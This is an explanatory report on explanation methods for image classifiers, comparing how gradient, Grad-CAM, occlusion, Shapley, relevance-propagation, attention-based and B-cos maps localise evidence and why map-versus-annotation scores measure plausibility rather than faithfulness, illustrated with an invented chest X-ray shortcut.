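# Which explanation methods localise features in images, which cannot, and why location matters to users

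## What it means for an explanation to localise

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which follow millions of numbers set during training rather than rules written by a programmer, so reading the code does not show why an image received its label. Explanation methods are meant to show this. Some name a concept, some retrieve a similar image from the training data, some write a sentence, and some lay a heatmap over the image. The heatmap, usually called an attribution map or saliency map, gives each pixel or region a score for how much it counted towards one output. People tend to read it as showing which part of the image the model relied on.

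An invented case shows why that reading needs care. A developer trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats the sicker patients, and its radiographers place a small metal letter in the top right-hand corner of every X-ray. The letter predicts the label about as well as the lungs do and is much easier to detect, so the network learns to rely on it. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, is called a shortcut. The relevant region, the part of the image that should decide the answer, is the clouded patch of lung. Real datasets can also contain shortcuts. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of brain scans in which information outside the tumour is enough to predict the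 tumour's type.

### From pixels to a class score

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and a last step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An attribution map explains the logit or probability of one class. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the logit, while Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, explain the softmax probability. Either way, the map depends on the class as well as the image, so the same X-ray has one map for "pneumonia" and another for "healthy". Elisha's group add that "why A?" and "why A and not B?" are different questions, which may call for different maps.

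A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. A high value in a cell means that the filter's pattern appears near that position in the image. Later layers slide their filters over the feature maps of earlier ones, and at a few points the filters move in steps of two, which halves the grid's width and height. In ResNet-50, a standard CNN, these steps shrink each side of the image by a factor of 32, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells.

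The input pixels that can influence a cell make up its receptive field. With one 3-by-3 layer the field is three pixels wide, with two it is five, with three it is seven, and larger steps multiply the growth. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a chain of *L* layers, where layer *l* has filters of width *k<sub>l</sub>* and moves them in steps of *s<sub>l</sub>*:

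$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

The receptive field of a cell in the last layer of ResNet-50 is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. A cell in the top right corner of the final grid can therefore, in principle, depend on a pixel at the bottom left. In practice, pixels near the middle of a receptive field influence the cell more than pixels at its edge, because they reach it by many more paths through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved for simplified networks that the influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of that curve grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full field grows in proportion to the number of layers. A cell's position is therefore a reasonable but uncertain guide to where its evidence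 lies.

The coarse grid also limits how small a target the map can reliably locate. A map computed on feature maps has one value per cell, and the smooth blobs in a published heatmap come from stretching those few values over the whole image. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) argue from geometry that the highest point of such a map reliably falls inside a target only if the target spans about two cells in each direction, or four in all. A smaller target may lie between cell centres, in which case the result depends on how it aligns with the grid. On a 7-by-7 grid each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the metal letter in the example could easily be too small.

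The other design is the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. It first cuts the image into square patches. An image of height *h* and width *w* yields *hw/p²* patches of side *p* (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021), so a 224-pixel square image with 16-pixel patches yields 196. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and includes one extra vector called the class token. In every layer, a step called self-attention lets each vector take in information from all the others. The network predicts the label from the final state of the class token, which does not correspond to any patch.

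In a vision transformer, even the first layer can draw on the whole image, so the receptive field does not limit where a vector's information comes from. Vision transformers learn to keep spatial information, but it is less clear through how many layers they keep it. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that single patch vectors are poor at predicting the label of the whole image, even in the higher layers of a model with a class token, and suggests that they still describe mainly their own patch. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), by contrast, reports that the final vector of one patch was enough to classify 75.75 per cent of images correctly, on average over patches, which suggests that the last layer mixes information from across the image. The two papers used different models and tests, but their disagreement is a reason not to assume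 that a patch's final vector describes that patch.

### Three claims in one word

Suppose the developer runs an explanation method on a film and reports that "it localises". In the weakest sense, this means only that the output picks out a place in the image. Any heatmap does this, even one made of random numbers, but the sentence "the film shows signs of infection" does not, because it gives no location.

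The developer may instead mean that the model used that part of the image. An explanation that matches what the model used is called faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no other region. For the X-ray classifier, a map that covers both the letter and the lung is unfaithful because the lung had no influence. If the classifier had relied on both, a map of the letter alone would be unfaithful because it omits the lung.

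Finally, the developer may mean that the highlighted place is where a radiologist would have pointed. Such an explanation is called plausible. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language models, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Work on images usually narrows plausibility to overlap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, because overlap is easier to measure.

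The last two claims need different evidence. Checking plausibility means comparing the map with the drawn outline. Checking faithfulness requires covering the metal letter, running the classifier again and seeing whether the probability of pneumonia drops. Akter's group stress that the result of this intervention can depend on what replaces the covered pixels. An X-ray with a grey square in the corner, for example, may resemble nothing in the training data.

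The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) runs almost exactly the invented experiment, using a white square in the corner of photographs as the shortcut for "automobile". The model scored 98 per cent on images with the square and 63 per cent on images without it. When the square was present, a map of pixel gradients peaked on it in 96 per cent of images, and Grad-CAM, a method that works from feature maps, did so in all of them. When the square was removed, the Grad-CAM map still peaked in that corner in 92 per cent of images, compared with 56 per cent for the gradient map. The textbook counts this in favour of Grad-CAM, on the grounds that the model relies on that spot whatever is there. That seems reasonable if the absence of the square also changes the score, but someone who saw only the photographs without the square would see the map highlight an ordinary corner with no apparent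 reason.

### Local and localised

The similar word "local" adds to the confusion. In the literature on explanation, "local" usually means that an explanation concerns a single prediction, and "global" that it concerns the model in general. Sarpong and Commey use "local" in this sense when they describe local attribution as splitting one prediction into contributions from its input features. Those features might be a loan applicant's income and age, which have no spatial location.

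An explanation is localised if it points to a particular place in the image being classified. "This film scored 0.9 for the concept *opacity*, and hence for pneumonia" is a local explanation because it concerns a single film, but it isn't localised because it doesn't show where the opacity is. An average of the attribution maps of ten thousand films, with a bright corner where the letters appear, is a global explanation. It can be displayed as an image and may be very informative about the model, but it doesn't point to anything in a particular patient's film.

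Papers use these terms differently, though. *SL-CBM* (2026) is about concept bottleneck models, which first score named concepts and then predict the class from those scores. The paper uses "locality" to mean position in the image, and its "locality faithfulness" includes the overlap between maps and annotated masks. In this report's terms, that overlap measures plausibility.

### When the map and the model disagree

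With the lung and the letter as the only two candidates, there are four possible situations.

| The map highlights | The model relies on | What a user concludes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the lung | the lung | the model reads the lung | correct |
| the lung | the letter | the model reads the lung | wrong: the user trusts a model that will fail where there are no letters |
| the letter | the letter | the model has learned a shortcut | correct, although the map misses the lung |
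| the letter | the lung | the model has learned a shortcut | wrong: the user rejects a sound model |

The user can see which part of the image the map highlights but has to guess which part the model relies on. A map that highlights the lung looks the same whether the model relies on the lung or on the metal letter in the X-ray. If the model relies on the letter, the map is dangerous because it gives the user no reason to check further. When the hospital approves the classifier and sends it to a clinic that uses no metal letters, the classifier begins to miss pneumonia. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case when an explanation has legal consequences.

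The opposite mismatch, where the map highlights the letter but the model relies on the lung, is less serious. The developer may crop the corners, retrain, and find that performance has not changed, because the model was not using the letter. The map at least gives someone a reason to run the check that would show it is wrong.

When a model relies on a letter in the image, the user needs a map that highlights the letter, but any score that compares maps with outlines of the lung will penalise that map. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that maps pointing outside the annotated box are arguably the most insightful, since they indicate that the classifier is using an unexpected part of the image. For the same reason, *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) recommends pairing a comparison against human boxes with a test of which regions affect the classifier's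 output. If a map fails the comparison but passes the test, the model has found an effective but counterintuitive way of doing the task.

The table is simplified in two ways. A real classifier may use both the lung and the letter, in proportions that vary from film to film. A map also shows only where the model found its evidence, not which feature it used there. If the radiographers had placed the letter over the lung, a map highlighting the lung would be both faithful and plausible, even though the model was still relying on the letter.

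### Scoring a map against a drawn region

Three measures recur in the evidence on localisation, and all of them compare a map with a region that someone has annotated.

The pointing game, from *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), uses only the highest point of the map. That point is a hit if it lies inside the annotated region and a miss otherwise, and the score is the proportion of hits. The original version widened each region by 15 pixels so that maps only seven cells across would not be at a disadvantage.

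*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the energy pointing game (EPG), which takes in the whole map. With *L<sub>ij</sub>* for the positive score in row *i* and column *j*, and *R* for the annotated region, it is the share of the total score that falls inside:

$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in R} L_{ij}}{\sum_{(i,j)} L_{ij}}$$

To compute intersection over union (IoU), one first makes the map binary by keeping only the cells above some threshold. IoU is the number of cells shared by the kept area and the annotated region, divided by the number of cells in at least one of them.

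The 4 by 4 attribution map below illustrates the differences for one chest X-ray. The clouded patch runs diagonally through the lung and covers the four cells in bold. The metal letter is at the top right.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **3** | **0** | 0 |
| Row 4 | **0** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The highest cell, with a score of 3, lies in the clouded patch, so the pointing game gives a hit. The scores add up to 10, of which 4 fall in the patch, so EPG is 0.4. Half of the total lies in and around the corner with the letter, but the pointing game doesn't measure that. For IoU, a threshold at half the maximum keeps two cells, the 3 and the 2. One of them is in the patch, and the kept cells and the patch together cover five cells, so IoU is 1/5, or 0.2.

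These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what an uninformative map would score. A uniform map puts 4/16 of its score in the patch, so its EPG is 0.25, and a randomly placed peak would hit the patch with the same probability. Shahbodaghkhan's group divide EPG by the region's share of the image and call the result lift, so a uniform map has a lift of 1. The map above has a lift of 1.6.

To save time, the annotator might draw a rectangle around the patch instead of tracing it. The rectangle covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 1 to 3, which is nine of the sixteen cells. A random peak now scores a hit with probability 9/16, or 0.56. The EPG of the map stays at 0.4 because the five added cells all hold zero, but a uniform map would get 0.56, so the lift falls to 0.71. Changing only how the annotator drew the region has moved the map from scoring above a uniform map to scoring below one.

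On real benchmarks, a method that ignores the content of the image can still score well. For 1,000 photographs, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, put the chance of a random hit at about 0.6 with boxes, whereas a random map has an EPG of only 0.18 against exact outlines. In the original pointing game paper, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5 per cent on one set of photographs and 27.7 per cent on a more crowded one. On chest X-rays, Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, found that a box in a fixed position located an enlarged heart every time under a lenient criterion, because the heart is in much the same place in every X-ray.

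Small changes in scoring can also affect the result. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a stricter pointing game, which keeps the brightest part of the map up to a given share of the total score and counts a hit only if all of it lies in the box. The example map still hits at 30 per cent but misses at 50 per cent, because the corner cell is then included. IoU penalises excess size. Qiu points out that a predicted box ρ times as large as the annotation cannot score above 1/ρ, however well centred it is. Some variants of IoU divide by the predicted area alone, which favours predictions that are too small. A map with a single bright cell in the patch would score a perfect 1.

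One can compute all of these scores from the map and the annotation without running the classifier again, so they measure plausibility. They bear on faithfulness only if one already knows that the model relies on the annotated region. Akter's group trained a brain-scan classifier to keep its Grad-CAM maps consistent when the scan was flipped or cropped. The share of map peaks inside the tumour rose from 27 to 36 per cent, but faithfulness did not consistently improve. Of three tests that measure how the class score changes when the scan is altered, one improved, one got worse and one did not change.

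## Methods that score pixels or regions

The pointing game, EPG and IoU are all computed from a finished map, but the methods that produce these maps define a pixel's value in different ways. It may be the effect of changing the pixel slightly, the effect of removing it, its share of the class score, or the amount of attention that flows from it to the output. These four values can be quite different for the same model and X-ray without any of them being wrong.

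In the formulas below, *f<sub>c</sub>(x)* is the logit of class *c* for image *x*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the brightness of pixel *i*.

### Gradients

The oldest approach measures the effect of a small change. If pixel *i* becomes slightly brighter while all other pixels stay as they are, the logit rises or falls at some rate, and that rate is the gradient. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, yields it for every pixel in one backward pass. The usual map shows the size of the gradient and drops its sign:

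$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A gradient map has one value per pixel, so it is as fine as the image. In theory, it also depends on the class, because the "pneumonia" and "healthy" logits have different gradients. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) reported in *Grad-CAM* that such maps nevertheless look nearly identical for different classes. They illustrated this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, using maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that also discards negative values during the backward pass.

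A gradient measures the effect of a small change, so once the score has levelled off, it can miss a pixel whose removal would lower the score. For example, a one-pixel model's score might equal the pixel's brightness up to 1 and stay at 1 above that. At brightness 2 the gradient is 0, although blackening the pixel would lower the score from 1 to 0. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies the gradient by the pixel's brightness, which also gives 0. Similarly, a pneumonia classifier whose score is already near its maximum because of the metal letter could have almost no gradient at the letter.

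Gradient maps are also noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image *N* times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and takes the average:

$$M_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}$$

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues defines SmoothGrad as the average of the signed gradients over noisy copies of the image, while Sarpong and Commey average their absolute values. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of absolute values is 3. Only the signed average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. If a paper reports only "SmoothGrad", readers can't tell which definition it used. VarGrad, a related method, maps the variance of the noisy gradients, so this pixel would score 9.

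The sign can also be lost later. Nishankar's group take the absolute values of each map and rescale them to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it. A pixel that counts strongly against pneumonia then looks the same as one that counts strongly for it.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, divides the score into shares. It starts from a baseline image *x′*, often a black one, moves in a straight line to the real image, and accumulates the gradients along the way:

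$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Averaging the gradient solves the problem in the example where the score levels off. Between brightness 0 and brightness 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score.

With more pixels, the values always add up to *f<sub>c</sub>(x)* − *f<sub>c</sub>(x′)*, a property called completeness. By the chain rule, the gradients at each point on the line, multiplied by the distances *x<sub>i</sub>* − *x′<sub>i</sub>*, add up to the rate at which the score changes. Accumulating this rate along the whole line gives the total change in the score.

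However, the shares depend on the baseline. A pixel that has the same colour as the baseline scores zero whatever its role, because the factor in front of the integral is zero. This is a problem when the baseline is black and the finding also looks black on an X-ray, as the air around a collapsed lung does. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two pixels, both of brightness 1, and a score equal to their product. Each pixel receives half of the score with the baseline (0, 0), but the second pixel receives all of it with the baseline (1, 0). Both results are correct, because each explains the change from a different baseline.

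Other baselines include a blurred copy of the image and the average training image, which is a uniform grey for the ImageNet photographs. Researchers also use many training images as baselines and average the results. Some replace the straight line with another path between the same endpoints, which changes how the total is divided among the pixels but not the total itself. Computers approximate the integral in 20 to 300 steps, so the method is slower than a plain gradient. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it took 0.48 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 for a plain gradient. A variant called XRAI averages the values over each segment of the image, which makes the map easier to read but prevents it from showing anything smaller than a segment.

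### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) works on the last feature maps of a CNN instead of its pixels. It requires a network that averages each of these maps over all positions and then computes the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. With *A<sup>k</sup>* for the *k*-th feature map, *Z* for the number of cells and *w<sub>k</sub>* for the class's weight on that map, one can swap the order of the two sums:

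$$f_c=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The bracket on the right has one value per cell, and those values form the map. Their average is the class score, apart from any constant the network adds, so in such a network the unclipped map divides the score among the cells.

Many networks have further layers between the feature maps and the score. Selvaraju and colleagues extended the idea to them by replacing the weight with the average gradient of the class score over all cells of the feature map:

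$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k\alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Suppose that a tiny network has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to clouding, which it finds at the top left, and the second responds to healthy lung texture, which it finds at the bottom right. For "pneumonia" the average gradients are 0.5 and −1, so Grad-CAM computes

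$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}-1\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\ \longrightarrow\ \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The last step sets the negative cell to zero. The healthy texture lowered the pneumonia score by as much as the clouding raised it, but in the finished map the texture's cell looks the same as the two cells where the network detected nothing. If this network were of the older CAM type and added no constant, the pneumonia score would be 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 0. The map would still show one bright cell, which the usual rescaling would make as bright as the peak of any other map.

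Selvaraju's group removed negative values from the maps because they wanted only the evidence for the class in question and reasoned that negative pixels probably belong to other classes. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended object and located it less well. Removing negative values makes sense for finding a cat in a photograph, but it suits a radiologist less well because the evidence against a diagnosis may decide the case.

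Averaging the gradients loses information too. The average of 0.5 for the first feature map could come from a gradient of −1 in the top left cell and +1 in the other three. Strengthening the clouding pattern at the top left would then lower the pneumonia score, yet Grad-CAM would still mark that cell as the strongest evidence for pneumonia. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own gradient and would give the cell 4 × (−1) = −4. Both methods' maps depend on the chosen class, because they use the gradients of that class's score.

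Other variants compute the weights differently. Score-CAM uses each feature map as a soft mask on the image and takes the resulting class score as the weight. This requires one run of the classifier per feature map, or 2,048 runs for ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM bases each feature map's weight on how far the class score drops when that map is set to zero. Eigen-CAM uses the main direction of variation among the feature maps and ignores the class, so it returns the same heatmap for "pneumonia" and "healthy".

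The finest detail any of these maps can show is one cell. On a 7-by-7 grid over a 224-by-224-pixel image, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. When Nishankar and colleagues made such maps for three newer transformers with a grid of this size, the cells were visible as square blocks.

Earlier layers have finer grids, such as 56 by 56 cells of 4 by 4 pixels each, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) argue that coarse maps are inadequate for some uses, such as when a dermatologist checks whether a mole's border is irregular. Their method, RefineCAM, computes a map at several depths, stretches the maps to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel stays bright only if it is bright at every depth, so the deep maps suppress the noise in the shallow ones, but the method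 cannot recover a region that any one of the maps has missed.

### Hiding parts of the image

The remaining approaches to CNNs include several that need no gradients. One hides part of the image and runs the classifier again. Occlusion slides a patch of grey or black across the image and records the drop in the score at each position:

$$M_p = f_c(x)-f_c(x\text{ without patch }p)$$

RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times, with coarse masks stretched to the image's size. A pixel's value is the average score over all the runs in which it was visible. LIME first divides the image into segments and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which segments are visible, where *z<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if segment *i* is visible and 0 if not:

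$$f_c(x_z)\approx \phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

The coefficients *φ<sub>i</sub>* form the map. LIME gives more weight to combinations that resemble the original image and usually limits how many segments can have a coefficient.

Shapley-value methods borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They reveal the regions of the image one at a time, in every possible order, and give each region the average rise in the score at the moment it appears. If *v(S)* is the score when only the regions in *S* are visible, *N* is the set of all regions and *d* is their number, region *i* receives

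$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the regions in *S* come before region *i*. The values add up to the full image's score minus the score with everything hidden. Computing them exactly requires scoring every combination of regions, and 49 regions have about 563 trillion combinations. KernelSHAP therefore samples combinations and fits the same linear formula as LIME, with weights chosen so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

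Two simplified pneumonia classifiers show how much these methods can differ. Each takes three regions as input: the metal letter, the clouded lung and the background. The first scores 1 if the letter or the clouding is visible and 0 otherwise. The second scores 1 only if both are visible. In the table, RISE hides each region half the time, and LIME weights all combinations of hidden and visible regions equally, without limiting the coefficients.

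| Classifier | Region | Occlusion | RISE | LIME | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Letter, lung (each) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Either is enough | Background | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | Letter, lung (each) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | Background | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When either the letter or the lung is enough for the classifier, hiding one changes nothing, so occlusion gives a blank map even though the classifier depends entirely on those two regions. LIME and Shapley values find both regions but give the same numbers for the two classifiers. A developer can't tell from these numbers whether the model would still work without the letter, whereas occlusion happens to show this. RISE gives the background a positive score in both cases because the background is often visible when another region raises the classifier's output. Only the differences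 within a RISE map are therefore informative, and Nishankar and colleagues found that RISE gave the most diffuse maps of the methods they compared on every network they tested.

All these methods explain the score of one chosen class, so their maps change with the class. The size of the patch, mask cell or segment limits their detail. They need only the classifier's output, so they work with any architecture, but they are slow. In the same benchmark, RISE took 0.67 seconds per image, LIME 1.5 seconds and occlusion 11 seconds, against 0.02 seconds for SmoothGrad.

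The replacement for the hidden part affects the result, much as the baseline does in integrated gradients. A developer can fill the hidden part with grey, a blur, or content from an image generator. The generator keeps the altered image realistic, but the result then depends on a second model.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides the score into shares, but without a baseline. It starts with the class logit at the output and distributes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. The amount that a unit receives is its relevance, *R*. The total should stay the same in every layer, a requirement called conservation. The basic rule divides the relevance of unit *j* among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed, which is the input's activation *a<sub>i</sub>* times the weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* between them:

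$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

A unit with inputs 3 and 1, weights 1 and −1, and relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and −1, so it passes relevance of 3 and −1 back to those inputs. This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.99, their sum, which is the divisor, would be 0.01, and the inputs would receive 600 and −598. The ε-rule prevents this by adding a small constant to the divisor, but relevance is then only approximately conserved.

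Other rules favour positive contributions. The *z*<sup>+</sup>-rule ignores negative weights and would give the inputs 2 and 0. The γ-rule increases positive weights by a fraction γ, and with γ = 0.25 it would give about 2.73 and −0.73. Each pair adds up to 2, so conservation does not determine how much of the evidence against the class remains in the map. Practitioners often use different rules at different depths of the network.

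LRP gives every pixel a value, and its maps change with the class because the process starts from one class's logit. It is also closer to gradient methods than its description suggests. Sarpong and Commey note that in a network with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and no added constants, LRP's ε-rule gives the same map as gradient × input.

### Following the attention

Vision transformers contain an apparent record of where information comes from. In each layer, an attention matrix *A* holds a weight for every pair of vectors, which states how much of one vector the other takes in. Attention rollout averages the matrix over the layer's parallel attention heads, mixes it half and half with the identity matrix *I* (because each vector also keeps its own content) and multiplies the results across layers:

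$$R_\ell=\tfrac12\,(A_\ell+I)\,R_{\ell-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

If the class token in the first layer gives weight 0.5 to the lung patch, 0.1 to the patch with the letter and 0.4 to itself, the class token's row becomes 0.25, 0.05 and 0.7. After the last layer, that row's entries for the 196 patches form a 14-by-14 map, where each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels.

Rollout doesn't use a class score, so it gives one map per image, the same for "pneumonia" as for "healthy". The map shows how much of each patch the network mixed in, but not whether the patch's content raised the class score, lowered it or had no effect.

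Later methods restore information about the class. One well-known group weights the attention matrices by the gradients of the class score before combining them. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) criticises most methods that combine attention with gradients for using the gradients only to reweight whole attention heads or to compute a separate score. Its own method uses the class evidence directly in the step that carries relevance from patch to patch.

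AttnLRP, from 2024, extends relevance propagation to transformers. An attention step multiplies the attention matrix by a matrix of values, both of which depend on the image, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The attention matrix comes from a softmax, which AttnLRP approximates with a linear function around the current input. It then divides the attention matrix's relevance between the query and key vectors, which determine the attention weights. The resulting map depends on the class and has a value for every pixel.

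Researchers dispute how well AttnLRP conserves relevance. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found that the softmax approximation preserved only 0.29 of the total relevance. Treating the attention weights as constants and sending all relevance through the values preserved 0.82. The first version located objects better on a standard transformer, but they chose the second because its map comes closer to dividing up the score.

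### What fails on transformers

Few users of transformers start from these purpose-built methods. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, searched three publication collections and found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a transformer. Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, and 26 either justified applying the method to a transformer or explicitly relied on earlier work that had.

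Grad-CAM needs feature maps, which a plain vision transformer doesn't have, so the user has to arrange the patch vectors in a grid and treat each of their components as a feature map. Using the final layer's output produces a blank map, because the classifier uses only the class token there and the class score has no gradient with respect to the patch vectors. The widely used library pytorch-grad-cam instead takes the patch vectors from the start of the last block, before the final attention step, where they can still affect the class token and their gradients are not zero.

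Grad-CAM can be applied to a transformer in many ways. Wall and colleagues list six places within a block to take the features from and two ways to average the gradients. In a standard model with 12 blocks, these choices alone give 144 maps for one image and one class. In their examples, some maps concentrate on the dog in the photograph, while others highlight its surroundings or look almost like negatives of the first maps. If researchers report only that they used Grad-CAM on a transformer, readers can't tell which map they are looking at or whether the researchers picked it because it looked convincing.

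Newer transformers also change the attention step. Swin restricts attention to small windows, PVT shrinks the grid of patches before comparing them, MaxViT alternates between local and image-wide attention, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear calculation that needs less compute. Attention rollout reads the class token's row of the attention matrix, so it is undefined on the versions in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, none of which has a class token. AttnLRP has no published rules for their attention steps.

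| Method | Requires | Finest detail (224-pixel image) | Depends on class | Plain vision transformer | Swin, PVT, MaxViT, EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | gradients | one pixel | yes | defined, often noisy | defined, often noisy |
| Grad-CAM | a grid of features | one cell, often 32 × 32 pixels | yes | defined after further choices | defined, unreliable on EfficientViT |
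| Occlusion, RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP | the output only | one patch, mask cell or segment | yes | defined | defined |
| Attention rollout | softmax attention and a class token | one patch, often 16 × 16 pixels | no | defined | undefined |
| Classic LRP | a rule for every operation | one pixel | yes | does not run | does not run |
| AttnLRP | a rule for every operation | one pixel | yes | defined | no published rules |

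The two papers led by Nishankar disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. *HiLRP* attributes the failure to the lack of a final grid of features. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues found a 7-by-7 grid, the same size as Swin's. They suggest that linear attention lets every cell draw on the whole image, which makes the features nearly uniform, so the peak of the map no longer falls on the object. The benchmark's explanation is more convincing because they inspected the network directly.

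Grad-CAM++, a variant meant for images with several objects of the same class, uses weights that are ratios of higher-order derivatives. When a model uses image-wide attention, the terms in the denominator can cancel, making the weights enormous or meaningless. On MaxViT, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images.

Nishankar and colleagues still recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for everyday use, except on models with linear attention. They would use attention rollout only where stability matters more than precise location.

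### Relevance rules for newer transformers

*HiLRP* extends relevance propagation to the newer designs, which arrange the same few types of operation in different ways. These are linear maps, products of two matrices that both depend on the image, normalisations and gates that rescale values, and reindexing steps that only move values, such as cutting a grid into windows. HiLRP has one rule for each type. It divides relevance through linear maps with the γ-rule, treats one factor of each product and the divisor of each normalisation as constants, and carries relevance along unchanged when values move. If every step conserves total relevance, so does any sequence of steps, and a new arrangement of these operations needs no new rule.

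A suitable rule for normalisation layers prevents an error that is easy to miss. Doubling all the inputs to a normalisation layer leaves its output the same. For any function with that property, gradient × input adds up to exactly zero, so software that computes relevance this way loses all of it at such a layer. On five newer transformers, Nishankar's group saw relevance either vanish or grow several times over when they applied AttnLRP without suitable rules. The maps still peaked on the object, because values that add up to zero still have a highest point, so the pointing game would have rated them as good.

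HiLRP also has limitations. Added constants and stabilising terms absorb some relevance, and its rules do not cover a normalisation used in MobileViT. Models that mix patches by another mechanism, such as state-space models, would need a fifth rule.

### B-cos networks

All the methods so far explain a classifier after training. B-cos networks change the classifier so that a map follows directly from its computation. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs *x* by its weights *w* and adds up the results, which equals ‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖ cos *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the two vectors. *COMIX* (2025), which builds on these networks, gives the replacement as

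$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\|w\|\,\|x\|\,|\cos\theta|^{B}\,\mathrm{sign}(\cos\theta)$$

With *B* = 1, this is an ordinary unit. With *B* = 2, the output shrinks whenever the input points in a different direction from the weights. The unit can then respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that matter for the task. *B-cos Networks* (2022) confirmed that this alignment increases with *B*.

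The output also equals the ordinary sum multiplied by |cos *θ*|<sup>*B*−1</sup>. For a given image that factor is fixed, so each unit acts as a linear unit with rescaled weights. The layers then combine into a single matrix *W(x)*, and the class score is the class's row of that matrix times the image. Multiplying each entry of the row by its pixel gives a map with a value for every pixel, and these values add up exactly to the score. The map depends on the class and requires no baseline or choice of rule.

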